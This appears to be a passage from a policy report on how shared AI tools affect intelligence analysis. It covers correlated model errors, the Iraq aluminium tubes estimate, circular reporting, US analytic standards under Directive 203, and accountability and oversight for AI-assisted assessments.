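The analysts had to estimate the chances that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, a problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Half of the analysts had just trained in the technique and used it. They were slightly less accurate than the half who worked however they liked.

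Mandel and colleagues got much better results from a statistical correction. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. The participants were real analysts, but they averaged only 14 months' experience, and the exercise gave them exact figures that real cases never supply. Filling in the grid might still help an analyst notice an explanation that an AI draft left out, but an office can't assume that doing so has dealt with the tool's influence.

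### Whether small offices are more exposed

Averaging works only if several people judge the same question. If an office has one specialist on Central Asian banks who writes every paper about them, it has no other analyst's estimates to average with the specialist's. The office could ask the AI for a second estimate, but that does little good if the specialist has already read the AI's draft.

Small offices may also have fewer people to review a draft. Suppose each reviewer catches 40 percent of serious errors. One reviewer would miss 60 percent, while three working independently would miss about 22 percent. A large agency's real advantage over a small office is probably smaller, since three people reading the same fluent draft may overlook the same things. Workload also matters. The DEA's intelligence office was producing nearly 40 products every working day when auditors examined it, which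 can't have left long to review each one.

On the other hand, a small office's specialists may know their subject well enough to spot an error that a busy generalist at a larger agency would miss. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger. None of the experiments on reliance compared large offices with small ones or varied the number of reviewers, and the inspectors general did not look at how analysts treated AI output.

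An office can test whether its own analysts trust an AI tool too much. Once a quarter, a supervisor could plant one factual error in each of ten AI drafts, pass them through the normal process, and stop them before they reach a reader. The supervisor only needs to know what the source documents contain, so the test works even when nobody can tell whether a paper's main judgement is right. If seven of the ten errors survive, the analysts are accepting far more of the tool's claims than they check.

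## Shared models and the loss of independent judgement

Governments keep several analytic offices partly so that one can dispute a draft that another's reviewers have approved. When the US intelligence community writes a National Intelligence Estimate, its most authoritative kind of assessment, the agencies argue over a common text, and those that still disagree can record a dissent. Several offices cost more than one, but when they all reach the same answer, a policymaker has better grounds to believe it.

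Consulting several intelligence offices is more reliable than consulting one only if their judgements are at least partly independent, so that when one office is wrong, the others are not much more likely to be wrong too. Intelligence offices are never fully independent. They read many of the same reports, so to some extent they tend to be wrong on the same questions. If small offices share a larger agency's AI tool, their errors may overlap more. No single office would necessarily notice, because its own accuracy might not change.

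### The aluminium tubes

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, a National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Much of the case rested on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two other large agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The small intelligence offices of the Energy and State departments thought they were more likely for rockets.

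Energy's office could call on the department's centrifuge experts and national laboratories. One laboratory concluded that such tubes could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions as those in an Iraqi artillery rocket, which Energy had described in detail more than a year earlier. State's bureau agreed with Energy about the tubes and went further, judging the evidence too weak to show that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", according to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004). The documents behind those reports turned out to be forgeries. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had probably wanted the tubes for rockets.

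The majority's case was weaker than the number of agencies behind it suggested. The CIA cited the Defense Department's conventional weapons specialists, who had judged the tubes highly unlikely to be for rockets. But the specialists' two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. An agency that relied on their judgement added to the majority but contributed no evidence about rockets. A shared AI tool could have the same effect on many more questions.

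The CIA also made it harder for others to check its work. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the agency tested the tubes without inviting Department of Energy experts. One of its analysts told the committee's staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." The agency also kept information about important sources from analysts at other agencies who needed it.

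The dissenters were not fully independent either. Energy's office rejected the argument about the tubes but still accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of the uranium reports. According to the Arms Control Association, one of its analysts later told a presidential commission that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding it. State's agreement about the tubes may also have added little, since Energy had the centrifuge experts.

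The Senate committee blamed "group think" for much of the failure. Analysts across the community presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and nobody used the formal methods for challenging assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate. A senior official involved in the estimate said that outside reviewers would have been "an amen chorus". The agencies made these mistakes without sharing any AI, so it would be unfair to compare offices that use a common tool with an ideal in which every office reaches its own judgement.

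Still, the dissents gave readers of the estimate a specific reason to doubt it. By 2024, the Energy Department's intelligence office was using AI from other agencies. If its analysts had asked a CIA AI assistant about the tubes in 2002, the software might well have answered from the CIA's own papers. Specialists who had studied the Iraqi rocket would probably have objected, but an analyst new to the subject might not have.

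### Three offices and one tool

A hypothetical example helps show what is lost when offices share a tool. Suppose three offices answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the questions, or 8, and right together on 512. They therefore agree unanimously on 520 questions and are wrong on only about 1.5 percent of those.

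Now suppose that on half the questions all three adopt the answer of the same AI tool, which is also wrong 20 percent of the time. The last column of the table shows the case in which they always adopt the answer of a much better tool.

| Results on 1,000 questions | Three independent offices | All adopt a 20 percent error tool half the time | All always adopt a 5 percent error tool |
|---|---|---|---|
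| Unanimous answers | 520 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 8 | 104 | 50 |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 1.5% | 14% | 5% |
| Split answers | 480 | 240 | 0 |
| Split answers on which the majority is wrong | 96 | 48 | 0 |
| All questions on which the majority is wrong | 104 | 152 | 50 |

With the weaker tool, the offices agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Each office is still wrong on 20 percent of its questions, so an auditor who checked the offices one at a time would not detect the change.

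The tool's greater accuracy is a strong reason to share it. The shared tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent for the majority of three independent offices. A policymaker who must act immediately on the majority view should prefer the shared tool.

But all 50 of the shared model's errors have unanimous support, while 96 of the independent offices' 104 errors have a dissent. If the policymaker can order more work on the split questions, and that work corrects more than about 54 of the 96 errors, the independent offices will have fewer errors left. They would have to rework all 480 split questions. That is far too many for daily updates on a conflict, but a government deciding whether to go to war could review every disagreement. The shared model's 5 percent error rate is also an assumption, and nobody could check it for strategic judgements.

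Economists and computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for the general problem of many decision-makers using the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that can each use a shared algorithm to hire. The firms can end up with worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate on each candidate than their own methods, because both overlook the same good people. Intelligence offices that share a model might similarly all overlook an unpopular explanation that one of them would otherwise have taken seriously.

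*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that one shared system can combine many algorithms and so match or beat separate ones. In its hiring example, all the firms use the average of the estimates they would have made separately, and they lose none of the information. An agency that provides a shared assistant could have it put each question to several companies' models and combine their answers. This would help a great deal if the models made different mistakes.

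### Whether another company's model is a second opinion

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would raise the rate of agreement even for models with nothing in common. But models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

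The pattern also appears in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers to a prompt and compared their choices with reference labels. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 92 percent of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always occurred together.

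Under a standard formula, *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In the invented example where three offices adopt the weaker tool half the time, the correlation is 0.5 and the offices are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges. So if three offices each relied entirely on a different company's model, and the models' errors were as closely related as in this test, the offices might be no more independent than if they had copied a single tool half the time.

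When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller, weaker open-weight models to six leading ones from three companies, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Independent errors are useful only if the judges are also reasonably accurate, though, and the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the leading models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the larger group did better, with 71 percent against 68.

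*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can reject a right answer that some models give. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer. This is the reason for reading dissents, though nobody could have known in advance which dissenting model to believe.

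All these tests have answer keys. Forecasting is closer to strategic analysis, but the evidence there is weaker. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who stay near 50 percent for unrelated reasons would have highly correlated errors, since both errors would be near −0.5 when the event happened and near 0.5 when it didn't.

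Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This result is more worrying for an intelligence office, because replacing one of the models with another would not have removed the tendency to overestimate.

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. He found no clear effect, but the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to follow them.

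Buying a model from a second company restores some independence, but much less than a fully independent second model would. It restores even less if both models search the same document store, because both will miss any report that the search fails to find.

### When a summary comes back as a source

Offices that share a document store can also mistake one report for several. Suppose an informant of doubtful reliability claims that a general is planning a coup. It could go like this:

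1. The first office's assistant summarizes the informant's report and leaves out the doubts about him.
2. The office files the summary in the shared store.
3. An analyst at a second office asks whether a coup is likely. The search finds both the original report and the summary.
4. The second office's assistant writes that two reports point to a coup, and the analyst's paper goes into the store as a third.

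Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it long predates AI. The Senate committee found a similar problem in the Iraq estimate, which it called "layering". Analysts took the presence of a certain kind of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From that they judged that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons. They then relied largely on that judgement to conclude that Iraq was producing them again and might hold as much as 500 tonnes. The final version left out the doubts from the earlier steps.

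Discredited reports can also stay in circulation. In May 2002 the Defense Department's human intelligence service warned that one source on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories had made up his story. But the service did not recall his report, and it reappeared in the October estimate as apparent support for another source, who had also made up his story. A document store would keep returning such a report in searches unless somebody removed or marked it.

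AI could make circular reporting more common because it summarizes far faster than people do and rewords the material each time, so a reader may not recognize the original. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agents that retrieve documents, warns that a false claim in one intermediate answer can shape the next search and grow stronger with each round. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated a similar loop. A model answered questions from a set of references, and some of its answers were rewritten as articles, with the citations removed, and added to the references for the next round. According to the paper's title, the model's responses "collapse" when it retrieves its own work.

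An intelligence service can avoid removing the citations, the most dangerous step in that simulation. If every AI-written passage keeps a link to the original reports, software can count how many separate reports a claim comes from, however many documents repeat it. The service could also label AI-written text in its document store and exclude it from searches for evidence. Both measures are cheap, but neither helps when a person retypes the claim into a new paper without its source.

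### Keeping some judgements separate

An agency that wants an independent second model should choose one whose errors differ from those of the first. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, a less accurate model that fails on different questions may contribute more. Which company made a model is a poor guide to whether its errors will differ. In a small fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that two models from different families made more similar errors than two models of different sizes from the same family.

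Measuring shared errors takes more questions than a small office is likely to have. If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions, a test of 40 questions would find an average of 0.4 shared errors if their errors were independent, and 2.4 if the correlation between them were 0.56. Chance could easily hide that difference. With 400 questions, the averages would be 4 and 24. The agency that provides the tool could collect that many by pooling questions from all the offices that use it.

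Using a second model to check the first one's drafts is less reliable than it sounds. When Kim and colleagues had models grade one another, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Asking each office to record its judgement before it consults the tool would help more. Suppose the three offices in the earlier example do this, and the tool has a 5 percent error rate, with errors unrelated to theirs. Over 1,000 questions, most of the offices would disagree with the tool on about 144, and the tool would be wrong on 45 of those. It would be wrong on only 5 of the 856 questions where most of the offices agreed with it. The government could rely on the tool most of the time and still be warned of roughly nine in ten of its mistakes.

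Real offices would benefit less from this, because their errors would overlap with the tool's. The tool may already have chosen and summarized the reports the analysts read, so even a judgement they wrote down before consulting it would not be entirely their own. The offices would also have to do the analysis themselves before asking the tool, which is probably worth the time only for the key judgements of a major estimate.

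Rules that protect dissent are also worth having, but they must cover what happens after publication. The State Department's doubts about African uranium were in the 2002 estimate, but Kerr reports that some later papers left them out, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration that December. An AI tool asked to shorten an estimate could easily drop a dissent too. An agency could check this in an afternoon by having the tool summarize 20 old estimates that contain dissents and counting how many of the summaries mention them. But rules that protect dissent do nothing if nobody disagrees because every office has taken its view from the same tool.

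No public study appears to have measured whether shared AI has made intelligence offices' judgements less independent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence could start by counting how often offices dissent from joint estimates before and after they adopt a common AI assistant. Fewer dissents could mean that the offices had become less independent, or that a better tool had helped more of them reach the right answer. If the offices had recorded their judgements before consulting the tool, those records would at least show how much they already agreed.

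## Analytic standards and who answers for an assessment written with AI

After the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq, Congress passed a law in 2004 that led the US intelligence community to adopt common rules for its written analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains these rules. They apply to the analytic products of all 18 elements of the community, so an office that drafts with an outside AI tool must meet the same standards as one that drafts without AI.

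The directive contains five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. The fifth standard requires it to follow nine tradecraft standards:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgements.
3. Distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements.
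4. Consider alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Be relevant to the reader and address the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether a judgement has changed since earlier products.
8. Make accurate judgements.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The first version dates from 2007, and the DNI replaced it in January 2015. An amendment in December 2022 changed the role of ODNI's analytic ombuds, an independent official who hears analysts' concerns about bias or poor tradecraft. Another, apparently from June 2023, required annual training in the standards. ODNI appears to have published no later revision as of December 2026. The public text does not mention AI, but the rules cover it in practice because, under the first tradecraft standard, analysts should identify the methods behind their judgements, and a language model can be one of those methods.

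*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) was an early attempt to apply the directive to AI. McMahon, a senior US government analyst then at Harvard's Belfer Center, listed what a tool would have to do to meet the third and fourth tradecraft standards, which he chose because they were the easiest to test. For example, it would need to cite and quote its source documents and keep its assumptions consistent unless new information changed them. He thought AI tools might well do this, but wanted ODNI to update the directive to make clear that the human analyst is responsible for the analysis.

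At the time, many analysts had little chance to try. *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2024) found that managers had banned or severely limited generative AI, partly because policy guidance was unclear. Models have since improved a great deal, and a good one can now lay out a paper in the required form on request, but it is harder to tell whether the content is as sound as the form suggests.

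### One judgement and four standards

Suppose an analyst at the Treasury's intelligence office is writing about a country that fixes its currency's value against the dollar. The central bank defends the fixed rate by selling dollars from its reserves, so it will have to abandon the rate if they run out. The analyst asks a CIA-run AI assistant for help, and it drafts this sentence: "The central bank has almost run out of dollars and will abandon the fixed exchange rate this year."

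The draft cites two reports. Payment records show that the bank sold $2 billion in May. In a diplomat's cable, a finance ministry official says that the remaining reserves would pay for about seven weeks of imports.

The first tradecraft standard requires the analyst to describe how good these sources are. A model can copy any notes on reliability that the reports contain, but here it left out the cable's remark that the official was repeating a colleague's estimate. It also can't add information that nobody wrote down. For example, the diplomat may have told the analyst that this official exaggerates when he wants American help, and the directive lists a source's motivation among the factors that affect its quality. The model itself is not a source on the country's reserves, so a phrase like "AI analysis indicates" would wrongly present it as one.

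The directive assigns probability ranges to words that express uncertainty. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. The assistant can easily change "will" to "likely", but the analyst needs a probability estimate to justify the word. If the analyst asks for a probability ten times and gets answers from 40 to 80 percent, "likely" has little support. Ten answers of 70 percent would be more reassuring, but the model could be consistent and still be wrong.

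The analyst must also keep the likelihood of an event separate from her confidence in the basis for the judgement, and may not state both in the same sentence. The directive means the analyst's own confidence, so even if a model writes "low confidence" and gives a sensible reason, she has to decide whether she agrees.

The third tradecraft standard requires an assessment to separate evidence from judgement. The phrase "almost run out of dollars" mixes them, because neither report contains that claim. McMahon gives a similar example, in which a surveillance team sees a suspected spy drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the side of the road. A tool that reports only that he drove "evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. McMahon would accept the interpretation if the tool gave the facts first and cited a source on what counter-surveillance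 looks like.

A model can label sentences as evidence, assumption or judgement quite easily, but it is less reliable at handling unstated assumptions. The currency draft, for example, includes the unstated assumption that no ally will lend the country money. The directive requires analysts to state such assumptions when the argument depends on them.

Models are very good at thinking of alternatives, which is the first half of the fourth standard. The assistant could list ten ways the fixed rate might survive before the analyst had thought of three. Choosing among them is harder. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. McMahon wanted the tool to explain why each alternative was weaker than the main judgement. But a model will usually write a plausible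 explanation for whichever ranking the user asks it to defend, so the analyst should instead ask what evidence would distinguish the outcomes, and look for it.

After these changes, the passage might read:

> Payment records show that the central bank sold $2 billion of its reserves in May. A finance ministry official said the remaining reserves would pay for about seven weeks of imports, but he was repeating a colleague's estimate. We judge that the government is likely to abandon the fixed exchange rate by the end of December. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends heavily on one second-hand report. We also assume that no ally will lend the country money. A loan, or strict limits on buying dollars, could save the fixed rate, and we would change our judgement if we saw signs of either.

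A good model could have drafted every sentence of this, so a reader couldn't tell from the text whether an analyst had weighed the evidence or had asked the model to make its first draft comply with Directive 203.

### Tracing a sentence to a report

The difference has to come from a record kept alongside the paper. For the currency passage, it could look like this:

| Claim in the passage | Where it came from | What the record should contain |
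|---|---|---|
| The bank sold $2 billion in May | Payment records | The exact entries, and the name of the person who compared them with the draft |
| Reserves would cover seven weeks of imports | Diplomat's cable | The cable's number and paragraph, including the remark that the estimate was second-hand |
| The government is likely to abandon the fixed rate | The analyst's judgement; no report contains it | Her estimate before she read the draft (60 percent), the model's (75), her final one (65) and her reasons |
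| No ally will lend money | An assumption | The searches she ran for loan talks, their dates and what they found |

For the draft as a whole, the record should also include the model's version, the question, any instructions the CIA adds to every question, and a list of the passages the search returned. If somebody later finds a report that contradicts the paper, the list shows whether the search missed it or the analyst ignored it.

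A citation shows that a relevant report exists, but it does not prove that the sentence came from that report. The model may have written the sentence from its training, and the software may have attached a similar passage afterwards. This hardly matters for the $2 billion, as long as the payment records support the figure. But if the draft adds that the country abandoned an earlier fixed rate in 1998, and none of the reports mentions it, the claim came from the model and the analyst must find a source for it or delete it.

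*After the Intelligence Cycle*, published on the national security website The Cipher Brief, goes much further. It proposes that the main product should be a searchable, auditable log of the hypotheses an analyst considered and the biases they weighed, instead of the finished paper. It points out that finished papers usually leave these steps out and that AI makes them quick to record. A minister with ten minutes before a meeting still needs the paper, but the log could be very useful to a reviewer or an investigator.

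Its value would depend on how it was made. Software can reliably record which searches ran and which words changed. A model's explanation of its conclusion is weaker evidence, because it may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. McMahon wanted tools to meet NIST's principle that explanations must correctly reflect how a system produced its output, but nobody can yet guarantee this for a large language model.

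### The CIA's machine-written report

In April 2026, Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced the agency's first machine-written report. Press accounts differ on how far people were involved. Defense One reported only that AI had generated the report. Politico called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report", as quoted in Liberty Nation's *CIA Boasts an Intelligence Report Has Been Written by AI*, while The Decoder, relaying Politico, called it "fully autonomous". *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows* described an autonomous report "generated with AI assistance", which is close to a contradiction. Semafor made the strongest claim, that the CIA had created the first intelligence report written without human involvement, but added further down that it "may be the first".

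None of these accounts gives the report's subject, length or readers, or whether anyone checked it before it went out. The term "intelligence report" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either a write-up of what a source said or a finished assessment.

"Without human involvement" probably isn't literally true. Somebody at the CIA presumably chose the task, gave the system access to documents and decided what to do with the result. The phrase could mean that no person drafted the text or, far more seriously, that no person read it before it reached a policymaker. Ellis stressed that humans would still make the important decisions, which fits the first reading better. Government Executive (2026) also reported that people would stay in the process, but it was referring to the CIA's planned AI assistants, not the AI-written report.

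Directive 203 partly answers the question of who is responsible. The head of each intelligence element must ensure that the analysis it produces and disseminates meets the directive's standards, whoever or whatever writes it. The CIA's director is therefore formally responsible for the agency's reports.

The individual standards are harder to apply because they assume that an analyst exists. They refer to "the analyst's confidence", and they count a product as accurate only if the reader receives the message the analyst intended. If nobody formed a view, there is no such confidence or intention. The CIA could fix this by having a named person read each machine-written assessment, adopt its judgements and answer questions about them. This would be somewhat slower, but policymakers should not receive a judgement that no one at the agency is willing to defend.

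The same rule would be excessive for some simpler products. An official could answer for a daily digest of a foreign leader's public speeches by checking a sample each week. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reported that some AI-generated products based on satellite imagery were already reaching senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. A reader who doubts a count of ships in a harbour can ask for the photograph, but a judgement that a government intends to abandon its exchange rate can't be checked that way.

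### Whether a human decision is enough

An analyst is accountable for a judgement if she has to explain it and faces consequences if she did the work badly. Those consequences should depend on the work and not just on the outcome, because an event correctly given a 20 percent chance will still happen about one time in five. Strategic judgements are so hard to score that accountability has to depend mainly on the explanation. A model can produce an explanation, but it has no job or reputation to lose if the explanation is false.

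Officials often reply that people remain accountable because they still make the key decisions. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, made this argument in GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. She said AI can speed up processing, but the question is who takes on the risk and makes the decisions.

Martin's account of intelligence as delegation is useful for examining that reply. Policymakers delegate because they lack the capacity to collect and interpret the information themselves, and a small office that uses a larger agency's AI delegates for much the same reason.

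A policymaker can't redo an analyst's work, but can ask her how she reached her judgment. If she used a tool for part of the work, she can explain that part only if she can ask the same question of the tool or the people who run it. Having a human decide therefore preserves accountability only if the analyst can see the basis for the tool's answer, has time to check it and has the authority to reject it.

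Borrowing another agency's tool most weakens an analyst's ability to see what its answers are based on. The Treasury analyst can read the two reports that the CIA's assistant cited, if she has permission to open them. She may have no way to see the assistant's standing instructions, the documents the CIA left out of the search, or the results of its tests. If the instructions favour finished CIA papers over raw cables, she may mistake the CIA's opinion for independent evidence. A CIA analyst can't see inside the model's weights either, but she can ask a colleague how the search ranks reports.

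Analysts have little time to check AI drafts whether or not the tool comes from outside, but those in small offices may have even less. If AI drafted all of the nearly 40 products the DEA office produces each day, spending half an hour checking each one would take nearly 20 hours a day, or the full-time work of about two and a half people.

Some readers also act quickly. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes a false report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. This was operational intelligence rather than strategic analysis, but in either case an explanation would come too late if the military had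 already acted.

The analyst's authority is the least affected, because the CIA can't make a Treasury analyst accept an AI answer and Directive 203 makes the head of her office responsible for what it publishes. But she controls the paper and not the tool, so if the assistant keeps dropping doubts about second-hand sources, she can restore them each time but can't get the fault fixed.

An analyst can't reasonably be expected to see everything. She already relies on translators whose languages she can't read, and on CIA officers' descriptions of agents whose names she will never learn. But she can ask the translator or the officer how sure they are. A borrowed AI tool could fit into the same system if the agency providing it named people who had to answer questions about it. Without them, the claim that a human made the decision is true of the sentences she could trace to a report, but it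 hardly applies to what the tool left out.

### What to tell the policymaker

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public study of what readers of assessments written with AI should know. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for British ministers, commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute. The study ran from June 2023 to January 2024 and drew on interviews with people in assessment bodies and intelligence agencies, focus groups, and a tabletop exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-based intelligence in an invented scenario.

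The officials generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They also trusted an AI result more when a non-AI source supported it. Both reactions seem sensible, although the second can mislead if the supporting source is the same cable that the AI summarized. The officials' knowledge of AI varied greatly, and the study records their reactions in 2024 to systems much weaker than today's.

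Hughes and colleagues did not treat avoiding AI as the safe choice. British standards require comprehensive coverage, and an analyst who refuses a tool that can search far more material than she can may fail to meet them. They recommended several ways to keep policymakers informed:

- Standard wording for AI's limitations, and guidance on when an assessment should mention AI at all.
- A paper that any reader can understand, with technical details available on request.
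- Basic training for policymakers and their staff.
- Short, optional expert briefings before major decisions that depend heavily on AI.

The second recommendation suits busy readers, but it works only if they know there is something to request. A minister who doesn't know that AI chose the reports behind a judgement won't ask how well it chooses. The training could help, and Ellison's *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* makes a similar case for teaching analysts about AI. But trained readers still can't see test results that the providing agency withholds.

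Deciding when to mention AI is the hardest part. A good rule would be to mention it whenever it affected a major judgement in a way the analyst could not fully check. This would be better than labelling every paper "produced with AI assistance", which readers will soon ignore because it covers both a corrected comma and an invented conclusion. The currency paper might include this note: "An AI system searched 4,000 reports and found the two on which this judgement depends. We read both, but did not search the rest by hand." A reader could then ask for another day's work before acting.

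The CIA had apparently not settled its own practice by 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said that analysts were experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. Open questions included how to distinguish machine synthesis from human judgement and what standards should govern AI-generated text in finished intelligence. The opinion piece argues that agencies should redesign their standards, which were written for human work, rather than abandon them. That is probably right, but ODNI need not wait for a full redesign. It could amend Directive 203 to add a disclosure rule, as it did for annual training.

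Disclosure gets harder if policymakers question an AI system directly. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical ambassador who tests an assumption against other scenarios and receives a validated assessment in the half hour before a meeting. It is unclear who could have validated a new judgement in that time. An agency could limit such a system to quoting assessments that named analysts had already approved, so that those analysts would be answerable for what it said, although the ambassador would sometimes get no answer.

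### When the loan arrives

Suppose the currency judgement turns out to be wrong. In October an ally lends the country $5 billion, and the fixed rate survives. The Treasury analyst had written that no ally would lend money. An investigator finds that a report of the loan talks was in the document store in June, but the search missed it because the report spelled the name of the ally's finance minister differently.

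Five people or organizations had some part in this, and each can point to another:

| Who | What they should answer for | What they could reply in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The judgement, and checking the evidence behind it | "I searched for loan talks and found none." |
| Reviewer | Whether the paper meets the analytic standards | "The paper stated its assumption and considered a loan." |
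| Receiving office (Treasury) | Whether the tool suits the office's work | "The CIA had tested it." |
| Providing agency (CIA) | The search, the document store and telling users about known faults | "Nobody told us the Treasury would rely on it for this." |
| Company | The model, and its promises in the contract | "The model summarized what the search gave it." |

Every reply could be true. The analyst is most likely to take the blame because her name is on the paper, although she had the least chance of finding the fault. Punishing her would teach other analysts to distrust the assistant or hide their use of it, and the search would still miss names.

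The existing rules place most of the responsibility on the receiving office. ODNI's AI directive requires it to check that a reused tool suits its own purposes. In Britain, Hughes and colleagues similarly concluded that the body producing an assessment is ultimately responsible for evaluating the AI's accuracy and error rates. They also proposed a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, but each organization would still have to establish that a system works for a specific problem.

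That is a reasonable principle, because only the Treasury's office knows what it will use the search for. But that office can't evaluate error rates that the CIA never measured or won't share, and the company owes it nothing under a contract the office didn't sign. The responsibility would be fairer if the CIA had matching duties. The CIA could name an official who must answer other offices' questions about the tool within a few days, or within hours in a crisis. It could also rerun disputed searches on request, keep the records needed to do so, and warn every user when one office finds a fault. The company should have to give the CIA the same help with the model, and the CIA should have to pass on what it learns.

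American analysts already have one way to raise a problem that crosses agencies. An analyst who suspects that a tool is distorting her office's work must normally use her own element's procedures first. If those fail, or if she believes they won't keep her concern confidential, she can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds, who can handle concerns that involve several elements and start an inquiry. The directive doesn't mention faulty software, but a search that hides contrary evidence is plainly a tradecraft problem. The ombuds can't help with a fault that nobody has noticed, and in this example nobody would have noticed it until the loan arrived.

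## How AI in intelligence analysis is overseen

Oversight is checking by a body outside the chain of command of the people who built or used the tool. An analyst's supervisor also reads her drafts, but he shares her deadlines and budget, and may have chosen the tool himself. An auditor could have found the fault in the CIA's search before the loan arrived, perhaps by checking whether it returned reports that spelled the same foreign name differently.

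### Who can check

ODNI writes the common AI rules for all 18 elements. It sits outside the chain of command at the Treasury and the Energy Department, so it can make demands of their intelligence offices that their own managers might not. But it is also responsible for speeding up AI adoption. In October 2026 the DNI, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). The added role could give his rules more weight, or make him reluctant to write any that slow adoption.

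Inspectors general can examine an agency's records and interview its staff. They report to both the agency's head and Congress, but they can only recommend changes. The congressional intelligence committees can question both the agency that lends a tool and the office that borrows it, and Congress can withhold money. But the committees depend heavily on what the agencies tell them.

Courts act only when somebody sues. Anthropic could challenge its exclusion because it stood to lose contracts. Hardly anyone could sue over a wrong assessment of Beijing's intentions, and people harmed by one might never learn that it existed.

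ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer must report to the DNI on AI oversight at least once a year. Privacy checks matter a great deal for files that name Americans, such as the DEA's. But a tool that handles every file lawfully can still produce a wrong assessment of what a foreign government intends.

### What Congress asked for in 2022

Title LXVII, the part of the fiscal 2023 law that deals with emerging technology, told the intelligence elements to adopt AI faster. Its section 6721, which a database of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (2022), required three kinds of report:

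- Each element had 180 days to tell Congress what it was doing about AI and what money or powers it needed to go faster.
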